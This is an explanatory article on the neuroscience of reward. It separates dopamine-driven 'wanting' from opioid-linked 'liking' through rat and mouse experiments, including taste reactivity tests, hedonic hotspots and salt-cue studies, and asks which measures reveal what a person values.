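# Wanting, liking and which of them measures what a person values

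## What "wanting" and "liking" mean, and three ways to measure value

In the neuroscience of reward, "wanting" and "liking" name two brain processes that people tend to treat as one in everyday speech. "Wanting" is the pull that a reward, or a sign of it, exerts on behaviour. "Liking" is the brain's immediate positive reaction when the reward arrives. The two usually rise and fall together, since people mostly go after things they enjoy. But someone with an open bag of crisps on the desk may keep eating long after they have stopped enjoying the taste, and may stop only when a colleague moves the bag out of sight. In that case "wanting" has continued without "liking", and it seems to depend on seeing the bag.

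An anecdote like this proves little, because habit or boredom would explain it about as well. The case for two separate processes rests on experiments, first in rats and later in people, many of them by the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson at the University of Michigan. The distinction matters because people routinely treat behaviour, and sometimes brain activity, as evidence of what someone values. If wanting and liking can occur separately, anyone who infers values from one of them should explain why they chose it.

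### Four terms

Berridge and Robinson, in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, use "wanting" to mean incentive salience, the motivational pull of a reward or its cue. This pull depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. A cue is any sight, sound, place or thought that the person associates with the reward. The pull comes in pulses, when the person meets a cue or vividly imagines the reward. It is stronger when the cue is closely associated with the reward and when the person's dopamine system is more reactive at that moment. Stress, excitement, intoxication and a relevant appetite all raise that reactivity, so the same bag of crisps can pull strongly on someone who is hungry and stressed, but hardly at all on that person after lunch.

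Cognitive wanting is desire in the ordinary sense, a conscious aim at an outcome that the person expects to be good. Someone who wants to finish a degree or give up smoking can say what the goal is. Incentive salience, or "wanting", needs no such goal. Usually the two work together, and "wanting" adds urgency to what the person already wants. But they can conflict, as in Berridge and Robinson's example of a recovering addict who sincerely wants to stay off a drug but "wants" it after encountering a cue for it, and relapses.

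"Liking" is the core hedonic reaction, and researchers measure it mainly by watching faces. Sweet tastes make newborns relax their faces, lick their lips and move their tongues rhythmically, while bitter tastes make them gape and shake their heads. Berridge (2018) points out in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that apes and even rats make some of the same movements, so a taste of sugar can test "liking" in an animal that cannot talk. Felt pleasure is conscious enjoyment, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it.

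Berridge puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks to refer to processes that an observer can detect and that may or may not come with any feeling. Without the marks, the words refer to conscious states. Part of his evidence that such processes can occur without feeling comes from an experiment in which researchers flashed happy or angry faces at adults too briefly for them to notice. After happy faces, thirsty participants poured more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and offered more money for it than after neutral ones. Angry faces had the opposite effect. Neither kind changed participants' ratings of their own mood. This is good evidence that motivation can change without a change in mood that people can report. It is weaker evidence that the participants felt nothing, because a mood rating may miss a faint or brief feeling. The experiment also bears more directly on motivation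 to drink than on "liking" the drink.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, known for his earlier work on fear circuits in rats, now holds that an emotion is a conscious feeling and that verbal report is the best evidence of one. On that view, a rat's lip-licking is a reaction that doesn't establish whether the rat enjoys anything. Berridge replies that nobody can be certain about another adult's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. The dispute doesn't affect the definition of "liking", which covers reactions with or without a feeling, but it matters when someone claims that "liking" reactions show how good the sugar feels to the rat.

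### The brain regions involved

The dopamine neurons that matter here are in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem. They send long fibres forward to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain, and to regions around it. Neuroscientists call this pathway the mesolimbic dopamine system. The nucleus accumbens sends much of its output to the ventral pallidum, at the base of the forebrain just in front of the hypothalamus.

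"Liking" depends on different chemistry. Neurons in these regions also carry opioid receptors, proteins that respond to the brain's own opioids as well as to morphine and heroin. In a few small sites, which Berridge's group calls hedonic hotspots, a droplet of a drug that acts on these receptors increases "liking" reactions to a sweet taste. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* reports that these reactions double or triple, and that a hotspot is about a cubic millimetre in a rat and perhaps a cubic centimetre in a person. One hotspot lies in the ventral pallidum and another in the nucleus accumbens, where it takes up about a tenth of the volume. Stimulating the other nine tenths can produce intense "wanting" but, according to Berridge and Robinson, cannot enhance "liking" at all. So an observer who knows only that some part of the nucleus accumbens is active cannot tell whether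 "wanting" or "liking" is occurring.

### Why researchers took dopamine for pleasure

In the 1980s most neuroscientists, including Berridge and Robinson, believed that dopamine produced the pleasure of rewards. The belief goes back to a misplaced electrode. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would work for electrical stimulation of their own brains. Olds, a psychologist on a fellowship at McGill University, was new to brain surgery and had learned to implant electrodes from Milner, a graduate student. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, writes that Olds aimed for the midbrain in his first rat, but an X-ray showed the electrode well forward of it. The rat died before they had finished testing it, and they never recovered the brain to determine the electrode's exact position.

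*James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's account of the tests. Olds gave the rat a brief current whenever it went to one corner of a box, and the rat kept going back to that corner. At first he took this for curiosity. The next day he found he could steer the animal to almost any spot by giving it a short pulse for each step in the right direction. He then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze, with mash in both arms and the current halfway down the right one. The rat ran to the halfway point, stopped there and never went on to the food. In a later test, a rat could switch on the current itself by pressing a lever, and it pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenters cut the current after half an hour, it pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. Electrodes in parts of the hypothalamus eventually produced rates of 2,000 responses an hour.

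The obvious interpretation was that the rats found the stimulation pleasurable. Norgren explains that psychologists of the day treated reinforcement as another word for reward and took reward to mean pleasure. The leading theory of motivation held that animals act to get rid of unpleasant drives such as hunger and thirst, yet these rats were working to switch the stimulation on. Olds later wrote that many researchers saw the stimulated regions as a counterpart of the good things in life. Early reports from human patients seemed to support the pleasure interpretation, though Berridge and Robinson doubt that many of the so-called pleasure electrodes were very pleasant.

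Still, Olds and Milner counted only returns to a place and presses of a lever, which show how hard an animal will work to get something again. Olds once acted out the moment of discovery for his laboratory, playing the rat himself. In Thompson's memoir, his line as the rat is "whatever it was, I want to do it again", which doesn't mention enjoyment.

Researchers took roughly another twenty years to connect the effect with dopamine. They first suspected noradrenaline, a related chemical messenger. *Dopamine and Reward*, by the neuroscientist Roy Wise, recounts that drugs that block noradrenaline seemed only to make the rats sluggish, while drugs that block dopamine seemed to make the reward itself worth less.

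Wise's central experiment, published with colleagues in 1978, used rats that had learned to press a lever for food pellets. The researchers gave them pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors. On the first day under a moderate dose, the rats pressed about 200 times, as they normally did. After two days of retraining, they got the drug again and began normally but stopped early. In later tests they stopped even earlier. Other rats got no drug and no food on the test days, and their presses fell from 200 to 100, then 50, then 25. The drugged rats were behaving much like undrugged rats that got no food. Another group got its first three injections in the home cage and returned to the lever only after the fourth. These rats pressed avidly, so repeated doses alone did not explain the decline. Rats lost interest only after tasting the food while drugged, and Wise concluded that the drug made the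 food less enjoyable.

A runway experiment with brain stimulation supported the same conclusion. On each of ten trials, drugged rats left a start box, ran two metres and pressed a lever to receive the stimulation. They pressed the lever normally for the first six trials, ran normally for the first seven and left the box normally for the first eight. To Wise, this suggested that the rats were first disappointed by the reward and then lost motivation.

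Wise formally stated the anhedonia hypothesis in 1982. Anhedonia is the inability to feel pleasure, and the hypothesis was that dopamine is critical to the pleasure of rewards, so drugs that block dopamine take that pleasure away. Wise described dopamine signals becoming "hedonic messages we experience as pleasure, euphoria, and 'yumminess'" (quoted by Berridge).

Two thirds of the first published commentaries disputed the hypothesis or offered an alternative. The main objection was that the drugs impaired movement, but Wise has good answers. The rats started each session at full strength. After they quit, a signal previously paired with reward got them started again. Rats that pressed a lever for amphetamine pressed more under moderate doses of a dopamine blocker, as they do when the amphetamine is weak.

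These experiments cannot separate two ways in which a reward may lose its effect. The pellet may taste worse, or it may taste as good as ever but no longer keep the rat wanting to press the lever. Either would make a rat stop responding after some experience of food under the drug. Even the slowdown at the end of the runway, the closest thing to visible disappointment, is a drop in lever-pressing, which measures effort rather than how good the pellet tastes.

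Telling these possibilities apart required a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on how hard an animal worked. Berridge and his colleagues measured pleasure by watching rats' faces, and the results contradicted the pleasure view. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, report that most specialists have since abandoned that view, but that prominent addiction researchers still sometimes write as if less dopamine meant less pleasure. Robinson and Berridge have a stake in this argument, but the passages they quote from other researchers are fairly clear.

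### Three questions about value

Olds, Milner and Wise measured how hard animals worked and drew a conclusion about how good something felt. It is just as easy to slide from one claim to another when someone says that a signal "measures what a person values". The signal might be a brain recording, a facial reaction or a choice, and the claim about it might be any of these:

- It predicts what the person will do.
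- It tracks how good the outcome feels to the person.
- It shows what the person would stand by on reflection, or what is good for them.

Prediction is the easiest to check, at least in principle, because the researcher can record the signal and then see what the person does. Economists call the weight an outcome carries in choice its decision utility, and they distinguish it from experienced utility, which is how good or bad the outcome feels while it happens. Checking a signal against feeling is harder because the researcher needs separate evidence of the feeling, normally the person's own report, and has to decide how far to trust it. Berridge warns that people describing their emotions sometimes construct an account of what they think they ought to feel. With babies and animals, researchers can only observe reactions, and LeDoux's objection applies.

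Even perfect measures of wanting and liking would not show what a person endorses on reflection or what is good for them. Suppose a recording from the nucleus accumbens predicted every reach into the bag of crisps, and the eater's ratings captured exactly how much each mouthful pleased them. An observer with both records would still not know whether the eater, after thinking it over, would approve of the urge or wish to be rid of it. Philosophers call that kind of approval reflective endorsement. The observer also wouldn't know whether the crisps were good for the eater, which is a separate question because a person may calmly approve of something that harms them. Answering either question from the data requires a normative assumption, a premise about what counts as a person's good or real preference. For example, someone might equate a person's good with pleasure, or with whatever the person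 chooses.

We can ask the same three questions about each case that follows, beginning with rats. The question about reflection presumably doesn't apply to rats, because they don't review their own desires, but an outcome can still be good or bad for them.

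## Rats given sugar after changes to dopamine or opioid signalling

Wise's experiments did not show whether his drugged rats had stopped enjoying the food or had only lost the drive to get it. Researchers can tell these apart by putting food directly into a rat's mouth and watching its face. Berridge and his colleagues have done this since the 1980s, usually with sugar water, after removing or increasing dopamine in the rat's brain, or injecting opioids into chosen parts of it.

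### The taste reactivity test

In the early 1970s, Jacob Steiner described how human newborns react to different tastes, and Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren soon adapted his test for rats. Peciña and Berridge (2005), in *Hedonic Hot Spot in Nucleus Accumbens Shell*, used a typical version of the rat test. With each rat under anaesthetic, they ran a thin tube from the inside of its cheek to the top of its head. After the rat had recovered, they attached a pump to the tube and ran a millilitre of sugar water into its mouth over one minute. The rat sat in a box with a transparent floor and a mirror underneath, so a camera could film its mouth.

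An observer who did not know which treatment the rat had received then watched the film at a tenth of normal speed. Tongue protrusions and paw licks counted as "liking". Gapes, headshakes, chin rubs and flailing forelimbs counted as "disliking", which some papers call "disgust". The observer counted every gape, but scored repetitive movements in blocks of two or five seconds so that a long bout of rhythmic licking would not outweigh the rarer movements.

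The rat does not have to approach, choose or even swallow the solution, since it can let the liquid drip out. This makes the test very different from ones that measure lever-pressing or how much a rat eats.

Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, argue that the movements depend on how good a taste is to the rat, not just on whether it is sweet or bitter. Sugar and weak salt water taste different, but rats prefer both to plain water and respond to both with the same licking. They gape at bitter quinine and also at very strong salt water. The reaction to a single taste also changes with the rat's state. Hungry rats show more "liking" of sugar than full ones. If researchers give a rat a sweet taste and then inject it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, the rat later gapes at that taste instead of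 licking.

A rat's facial reaction to a taste can change even when the amount it eats does not. A salt-deprived rat normally seeks out a strong salt solution that it would otherwise reject, and its reaction to the taste changes from "disgust" to "liking". After damage to the central part of the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, a salt-deprived rat no longer seeks the solution, and it swallows no more than usual when researchers run the solution into its mouth. Its facial reaction still changes to "liking", which researchers would miss if they measured only how much salt the rat took.

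A serious reason to doubt that these reactions measure pleasure is that a rat can make them with very little of its brain. Grill and Norgren cut through rats' brains at the midbrain, disconnecting the forebrain from everything below. These decerebrate rats still licked at sweet tastes and gaped at bitter ones. Steiner saw similar reactions in infants with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the forebrain never develops. Most people would hesitate to say that such an infant enjoys sugar. If the reaction can occur without enjoyment in these infants, it might also do so in an intact rat.

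Castro and colleagues accept that the brainstem alone can produce the movements, but point out that the forebrain normally controls them. A decerebrate rat reacts to sugar the same way whether it is hungry or full, and cannot learn to gape at a taste that made it ill. Drugs and damage at particular sites in the forebrain also increase or abolish "liking" reactions in otherwise intact rats.

This is good evidence that the test measures more than a reflex. It is weaker evidence that the rat feels anything, because a forebrain could presumably adjust the reaction according to hunger without any feeling. The evidence linking the reactions to felt pleasure comes from a comparison with people. Hunger, fullness and learned aversions change how pleasant people say a taste is, and they change rats' reactions in the same direction. So the test probably tracks whatever makes a taste pleasant to a person,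 but it cannot establish that a rat consciously enjoys the taste. The test also works only for tastes, so its results may not apply to drugs, money or company.

### Removing dopamine

Berridge and Robinson first gave rats drugs that block dopamine receptors, as Wise had done, and found no change in the rats' reactions to sweetness. They had expected a rat without dopamine to lick less at sugar and perhaps gape at it, as it should if dopamine produced the pleasure of food.

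In experiments that began with a 1989 paper by Berridge, Venier and Robinson, the researchers then removed almost all the dopamine by injecting rats' brains with 6-hydroxydopamine, a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons. Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and in the dorsal striatum, a larger region above it. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they showed normal "liking" reactions when the researchers ran a sweet solution into their mouths.

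The dopamine-depleted rats' reactions to a sweet taste could still change in either direction. When the researchers paired the taste with illness, the rats learned to gape and shake their heads at it. A decerebrate rat cannot learn this, so the toxin had left more than the bare movements intact. In another test, the researchers gave the rats a drug that makes food taste better without acting on dopamine, and "liking" reactions to a sweet taste increased.

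The remaining one or two per cent of dopamine could be enough for entirely normal "liking" and yet far too little to make a rat eat, but there isn't much reason to think so.

These rats are also a problem for the view that value can be read directly from behaviour. Their facial reactions showed that sugar was as good to them as to any other rat, and they would have starved without food, but an observer who saw only their actions would conclude that food was worth nothing to them. The facial reactions were a better guide than dopamine to how good the sugar was, although dopamine better predicted what the rats would do.

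The result also suggests that Wise's rats had lost the drive to press and not the pleasure of the pellets.

Experiments on mice genetically engineered to lack dopamine, described in the 2015 review *Dopamine in the Brain*, give partial support. The researchers gave some of these mice caffeine, which got them moving by an unknown route that does not involve dopamine, and let them find food in a T-shaped maze. On a later day they restored dopamine with L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and the mice showed that they had learned where the food was. The researchers concluded that mice without dopamine can like rewards and learn about them but cannot seek them. The evidence is better for learning than for liking, because the researchers inferred liking from what the mice did in the maze and not from their facial expressions.

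Some researchers reject the pleasure view but don't accept "wanting" as the alternative. *Putting desire on a budget*, a 2012 review by Beeler and colleagues, cites experiments by the psychologist John Salamone in which changes in dopamine did not alter which food rats preferred when both foods were free. When the preferred food required work, rats with more dopamine worked harder for it. On this reading, dopamine changes how hard an animal will work for a food but not how attractive it finds that food.

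The severely depleted rats did not eat at all, which is hard to explain on this account, though a supporter could reply that even picking up food takes some effort. The disagreement matters for measuring value because a signal of readiness to make an effort would be weak evidence of which of two things an animal prefers. But Salamone's results do not support the idea that dopamine is pleasure.

### Adding dopamine

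Even if rats need very little dopamine to enjoy sugar, extra dopamine might still make it taste better. Researchers had a possible example of this effect long before anyone tested it. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region near the base of the brain, makes rats eat, and large lesions there make them stop. The psychologist Bartley Hoebel suggested that rats ate more during stimulation because it strengthened the signal of a sweet taste, making the food taste better.

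In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested the suggestion with the taste reactivity test. Castro and colleagues report that electrical stimulation made the rats eat over four times as much food but did not increase their "liking" reactions to sugar. If anything, the rats showed slightly more "disgust" while the current was on.

Robinson and Berridge count this among the evidence that stimulating the mesolimbic dopamine system raises "wanting" alone. But an electric current excites every nerve fibre near the electrode, and many fibres in the hypothalamus are unrelated to dopamine. The result is therefore strong evidence against Hoebel's explanation of the eating but weaker evidence about dopamine in particular.

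Peciña and colleagues ran a more specific test in 2003 (cited in Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach, 2015, *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*). They used mutant mice with only about a tenth of the normal amount of the dopamine transporter, a protein that clears dopamine away after neurons release it. As a result, the mice had about 70 per cent more dopamine outside their neurons than ordinary mice. They ate and drank more. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, paused less and went more directly to the goal. But their facial reactions to sugar showed no more "liking" than those of ordinary mice.

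These mice had lived with extra dopamine since before birth, so their brains may have adapted to it in ways that an adult's would not. The depletion experiments avoid that problem, and the mutant mouse experiments don't use an electrode, which excites everything around it. Since the experiments have different weaknesses and their results agree, it is hard to believe that dopamine makes sugar taste better.

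The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls accepts results of this sort but thinks people make too much of them. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he argues that an animal normally wants a thing because of its reward value, and that wanting and liking diverge mostly when something artificial, such as an electrode or a drug like cocaine, interferes with dopamine. This is a fair point about how often they diverge, but it isn't evidence against the claim that they can. The artificial cases also matter for measuring value, because they include addictive drugs, which a great many people take.

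### Opioids in the nucleus accumbens

If dopamine does not make sugar taste better, opioids might, since injecting morphine into a rat's bloodstream or nucleus accumbens increases its "liking" of sugar. Peciña and Berridge wanted to know exactly where in the accumbens this happens. They concentrated on the medial shell, the part of the outer layer nearest the middle of the brain. A rat's medial shell has a volume of about 2.9 cubic millimetres.

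The researchers used DAMGO, a synthetic compound that stimulates the mu type of opioid receptor, the main target of morphine. They placed a fine tube in each side of each rat's brain, varying the position slightly across 44 rats so that together the sites covered the whole medial shell. Six more rats had tubes just above or below the accumbens for comparison. Each rat received no more than six injections, at least 48 hours apart, because repeated injections damage the tissue. On some days it got one of two small doses of DAMGO, and on others only salt water. Fifteen minutes after the injection, the researchers ran sugar water into the rat's mouth and filmed its face, and ten minutes after that they did the same with bitter quinine. On separate days they gave the rat an injection and left it for an hour with a dish of ordinary chow.

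A drug spreads after injection, so the researchers also had to find out how far it acted. They looked for Fos, a protein that many neurons make after a burst of activity, in the brains of other rats given the same injections. Fos rose within about half a millimetre of the injection and not much beyond. *Controlling feeding behavior by chemical or gene-directed targeting in the brain*, a methods review from 2013, notes that DAMGO need not have acted directly on the neurons that made Fos, since neighbouring cells could have activated them. Fos is therefore better evidence of where the drug had its effect than of which cells caused that effect.

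DAMGO more than doubled the number of "liking" reactions to sugar when injected into a site of about one cubic millimetre towards the front and top of the medial shell, and the higher dose more than tripled them. This site is the hedonic hotspot of the accumbens. Injections anywhere in the lower half of the shell, or just outside the accumbens, made no significant difference to "liking".

About a millimetre behind the hotspot, DAMGO instead reduced "liking" reactions below their normal level. Researchers call such a site a coldspot. The reduction was clear at the higher dose but only a weak trend at the lower one. DAMGO in this rear region did not make sugar disgusting. It also reduced the gapes and headshakes that quinine produced, so it may have dampened all reactions to taste, pleasant or unpleasant.

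DAMGO's effect on eating varied across the medial shell in a different pattern from its effect on "liking". It made rats eat for longer at nearly every site, apart from a strip at the very front. It usually at least doubled the time they spent eating, and at several sites the increase was over 800 per cent. In the coldspot, DAMGO lowered rats' "liking" of sugar but made them eat for more than four times as long as usual. This increase in eating also rules out the simplest mechanical explanation of the coldspot, that the drug had made it hard for the rats to move their mouths.

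However, the rats' facial reactions were to sugar water, while the food they ate was chow. DAMGO could have made chow taste better at sites where it had no such effect on sugar. There is no particular reason to think so, but measuring taste reactions to chow would have settled the question.

Castro and Berridge (2014), in *Opioid hedonic hotspot in nucleus accumbens shell*, mapped the region again with drugs that act on the three main types of opioid receptor (mu, delta and kappa). Castro and colleagues later reported that each drug increased "liking" in the same front upper quarter of the shell, so the hotspot is unlikely to have been an accident of one drug or one group of rats. Berridge's laboratory found a similar pattern with orexin, a peptide from the hypothalamus that has a role in hunger and arousal. Orexin increased "liking" of sugar only in the hotspot. At other sites in the medial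 shell, it made rats eat more chocolate without increasing "liking".

An injection that raises "liking" does not show that the brain normally uses that site to produce "liking". *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced "Liking" in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* (Mitchell, Berridge and Mahler, 2018) tested this with naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors. The researchers injected the hotspot with anandamide, a substance the brain makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Anandamide increased "liking" of sugar, and adding naloxone to the injection prevented the increase. Naloxone alone left normal "liking" unchanged. Opioids in the hotspot can evidently raise "liking" of sugar above its usual level, but a rat doesn't seem to need them there for normal "liking".

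### The ventral pallidum and other hotspots

Damage to the ventral pallidum does take normal "liking" away. The first sign of this came in 1962, when Philip Teitelbaum and Alan Epstein made large lesions in the lateral hypothalamus of rats. The rats stopped eating, and when the researchers put sweetened milk in their mouths with a dropper, the rats resisted it and let it dribble out. For years this result seemed to show that the hypothalamus made food taste good.

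The lesions were big enough to have reached the ventral pallidum, which lies just in front of the hypothalamus. According to Castro and colleagues, later researchers made smaller lesions to find the site responsible. Damage to the ventral pallidum made rats stop eating and gape at sugar, while damage confined to the hypothalamus only stopped them from eating. More recently, Chao-Yi Ho and Berridge narrowed the site to the rear half of the ventral pallidum, where temporarily silencing the neurons was enough to produce "disgust" at a sweet taste. Castro and colleagues knew of no other place in the brain where damage or silencing has this effect.

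The same rear half contains a hotspot of about 0.8 cubic millimetres. Kyle Smith and Berridge found that DAMGO there increased both "liking" of sugar and the amount rats ate. DAMGO in the front half, a coldspot, reduced both, whereas in the accumbens coldspot it reduces "liking" but makes rats eat more. Bicuculline, which blocks receptors for the inhibitory messenger GABA, made rats eat more wherever the researchers injected it in the ventral pallidum, but never changed their facial reactions.

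Berridge's laboratory then tested whether the hotspots in the accumbens and ventral pallidum depend on each other. Each rat had tubes in both sites on both sides of the brain. On one day the researchers injected DAMGO into the accumbens hotspot and an inactive solution into the ventral pallidum. On another, they gave the same DAMGO injection but put naloxone into the ventral pallidum to block its opioid receptors. They also injected DAMGO into the ventral pallidum and naloxone into the accumbens. Half an hour after the injections they filmed the rats' reactions to sugar, then gave them chow for an hour and a half.

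Blocking the opioid receptors in either hotspot with naloxone stopped DAMGO in the other from increasing "liking". But rats given DAMGO in the accumbens still ate more when naloxone had blocked the receptors in the ventral pallidum, even though their "liking" did not increase.

Hotspots also occur in the cortex, not only in the older, deeper structures that researchers have traditionally associated with reward. Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, list one in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, and one at the back of the insula, a fold of cortex on the side of the brain. Castro and Berridge reported both in 2017, after finding that opioids and orexin there increased "liking" of sugar. Other parts of both regions contain coldspots.

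Murata and Berridge found another hotspot in the olfactory tubercle, a region that receives information about smell and is continuous with the accumbens. In 13 rats, they injected the front inner part of the tubercle with DAMGO, orexin or muscimol, a drug that makes neurons less active. The number of "liking" reactions to weak sugar water rose to 173 per cent of normal with DAMGO, 183 per cent with orexin and 198 per cent with muscimol. In 12 other rats, they injected the outer part, where orexin and muscimol made no significant difference and DAMGO reduced "liking" to 61 per cent of normal. None of the drugs made rats lick before the sugar arrived, so the drugs increased the response to a pleasant taste rather than creating one without it.

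The researchers also measured Fos elsewhere in the brain after DAMGO injections and argue that the hotspots form one network that switches on together, though their evidence is thin. Fos rose in the hotspots of the ventral pallidum and orbitofrontal cortex, but neither increase remained statistically significant after they corrected for examining 22 regions. The accumbens hotspot showed no significant increase. The clearest rise was in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain that contains the mesolimbic dopamine neurons. That would fit a close connection between "liking" and "wanting", although Fos does not show whether the active cells were dopamine neurons, and the researchers did not measure how much the rats ate.

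### Why the separation is uneven

Opioids raise eating across almost the whole medial shell of the accumbens but raise "liking" only in the hotspot, so the location matters at least as much as the chemical. These results don't fit a division in which dopamine controls "wanting" and opioids control "liking".

To show the separation in both directions, researchers would also need a treatment that makes a normal rat "like" sugar more without making it eat more. Opioids in the hotspots of the accumbens and ventral pallidum increase both "liking" and eating. Rats may eat more because the food now tastes better, or the injection may increase "wanting" directly, as it appears to do at neighbouring sites where "liking" stays the same. The naloxone experiment favours the second explanation in the accumbens, because rats given opioids there kept eating more after the extra "liking" had gone.

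"Liking" can occur without "wanting". The dopamine-depleted rats "liked" sugar but never went to get any, and a drug could increase their "liking" further while they still refused to eat. But the toxin had destroyed these rats' motivation. In animals with a working dopamine system, the experiments described here raised "wanting" alone in several ways but did not raise "liking" alone.

Even a fourfold increase in how much a rat eats is poor evidence that the food has become more pleasant, because electrodes, bicuculline and opioids at many sites all increase eating without increasing "liking". A rat whose "liking" increases, however, will probably eat more as well, at least if its dopamine system is intact.

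A weakness of most of these experiments is that they used eating to measure "wanting". A rat may eat more because a drug has made it hungrier or slower to feel full. Incentive salience is something narrower, and food intake does not isolate it. The runway test in the mutant mice came closer to isolating it, and experiments in which rats pursue a cue for something unpleasant, or even painful, come closer still.

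### Recent work on "hedonic" eating

Much current research on pleasure and eating uses mice and doesn't film their faces. Researchers often call it hedonic feeding when an animal eats tasty food it does not need. This term can make the amount an animal eats look like a measure of how much it enjoys the food.

Marinescu, Kamal and colleagues (2026), in *The nucleus accumbens shell regulates hedonic feeding via a rostral hotspot*, studied one of the medial shell's main types of output neuron, the type with D1 dopamine receptors. They gave well-fed mice condensed milk and recorded the neurons' activity through an optical fibre. Activity at the front of the shell fell as the mice drank and stayed low for about ten seconds, while activity at the back rose briefly when they began drinking.

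The researchers then used light to activate the neurons while mice drank. Activating neurons at the front of the shell reduced licking in all 13 mice. Activating neurons at the back reduced it in 7 of 11, and the average change was not statistically significant. Mice also avoided a chamber where the light came on, whether it activated the front or back neurons, so unpleasantness alone can't easily explain why the front neurons had the larger effect on drinking.

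This front region is roughly where Peciña and Berridge found their opioid hotspot in rats. In the olfactory tubercle, muscimol increased "liking" by inhibiting neurons, and in Marinescu and colleagues' mice the neurons at the front of the accumbens went quiet during drinking. Perhaps a similar pause in firing allows both eating and pleasure. But the mouse experiment measured licking, and a mouse has to want the milk to lick at all. Castro and colleagues point out that dopamine-blocking drugs shorten rats' bouts of licking at sugar without changing their facial reactions. A fall in licking could mean that the milk tasted worse or that the mouse wanted it less.

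The results also differ from the opioid maps at the back of the shell. Opioids there increased eating in rats as much as they did at the front, but activating neurons there had little effect in these mice. The experiments used different species, and the opioids stimulated receptors on whatever cells had them, while the mouse experiment activated a single type of neuron. The difference therefore doesn't show that either map of eating is wrong, and the mouse results don't test the map of "liking".

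The same difficulty affects research on obesity. *Food Reward Alterations during Obesity Are Associated with Inflammation in the Striatum* (2022) reports an experiment in which mice ate an ordinary or a high-fat diet for four weeks, then chose between ordinary food and a food rich in fat and sugar. Lean mice strongly preferred the rich food. The obese mice showed no preference and ate about half as much of it as the lean mice. The researchers called this preference the "liking" component of reward, so on their reading the obese mice had lost some of their pleasure in rich food.

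That may be right. If so, diet alone caused an important change in "liking", without an electrode or an injection in the brain. But the obese mice had eaten fatty food every day for a month, and they may still have found the rich food just as pleasant but wanted it less because it was so familiar. A preference test would give the same result either way. Running the rich food into the mouths of both groups and filming their faces would show whether the obese mice had stopped "liking" it.

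## Rats drawn to a salt cue and to an electric shock

The amount a rat eats is only a rough measure of "wanting". Two experiments from Berridge's laboratory measured attraction more directly, by recording whether rats approached an object. In one, the object had been paired only with a disgusting taste, and in the other, it gave the rats electric shocks.

### A lever that predicts salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who developed the theory of addiction with Berridge.) One lever came out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube delivered salt water into the rat's mouth. The water was 9 per cent salt, about three times as salty as seawater, and rats will not usually drink it voluntarily. A second lever came out of the opposite wall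 with a different sound, and sugar water followed. Nothing followed a third lever. The rats received the liquids regardless of what they did.

The rats soon approached the sugar lever and nibbled it. They turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall while it was extended.

After at least 50 pairings of lever and liquid, the researchers injected the rats overnight with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce the brain signals of sodium deficiency. By the next day the rats had a strong appetite for salt. Laboratory food contains plenty of sodium, so this state was new to them.

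The researchers then presented the levers without any liquid, before the rats had tasted salt in the new state. The first time the salt lever came out, the rats went straight to it and within a few seconds were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections had not just made them more active or more interested in levers in general.

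Later that day the researchers delivered the salt water again. "Liking" reactions to it were 40 times as frequent as on any earlier day, and "disgust" reactions fell by more than half. Most of the rats had made some "liking" movements during the earlier test, towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, when they had nothing in their mouths.

The rats then had free access to salt for five days while their sodium returned to normal. In a final test without liquid, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution again. But they had been drinking a weaker salt solution, and may have noticed it becoming less pleasant as they recovered. The second reversal is therefore weaker evidence than the first that a cue's attraction can change without new experience.

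### "Wanting" against memory

The rats approached the salt lever even though everything they had learned about it was bad. The experiment therefore separates "wanting" from learned value, but not from "liking", because a salt-depleted rat also "likes" salt.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) concedes the same point about an earlier version of the experiment, which used tones instead of levers and recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum. Before the rats were depleted of salt, the neurons fired strongly to the sugar tone but not to the salt tone. Afterwards they fired at least as strongly to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, again before the rats had tasted salt while depleted. *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience* (Tindell, Smith and colleagues, 2009) describes this as the rats "wanting" something they had never "liked". They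 had not "liked" the salt in the past, but they would have "liked" it if they had got it now.

In Robinson and Berridge's experiment, nothing the depleted rats did to the salt lever had ever brought salt, so nibbling it makes little sense as a way of getting some. Earlier experiments left open the possibility that rats short of sodium were only looking for salt. Those rats had pressed more on a lever that once gave them salt, and had drunk more of an almond or banana flavour that researchers had once paired with salt. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have made it easier for their rats to find a second lever attractive, but the rats showed no new interest in the third lever.

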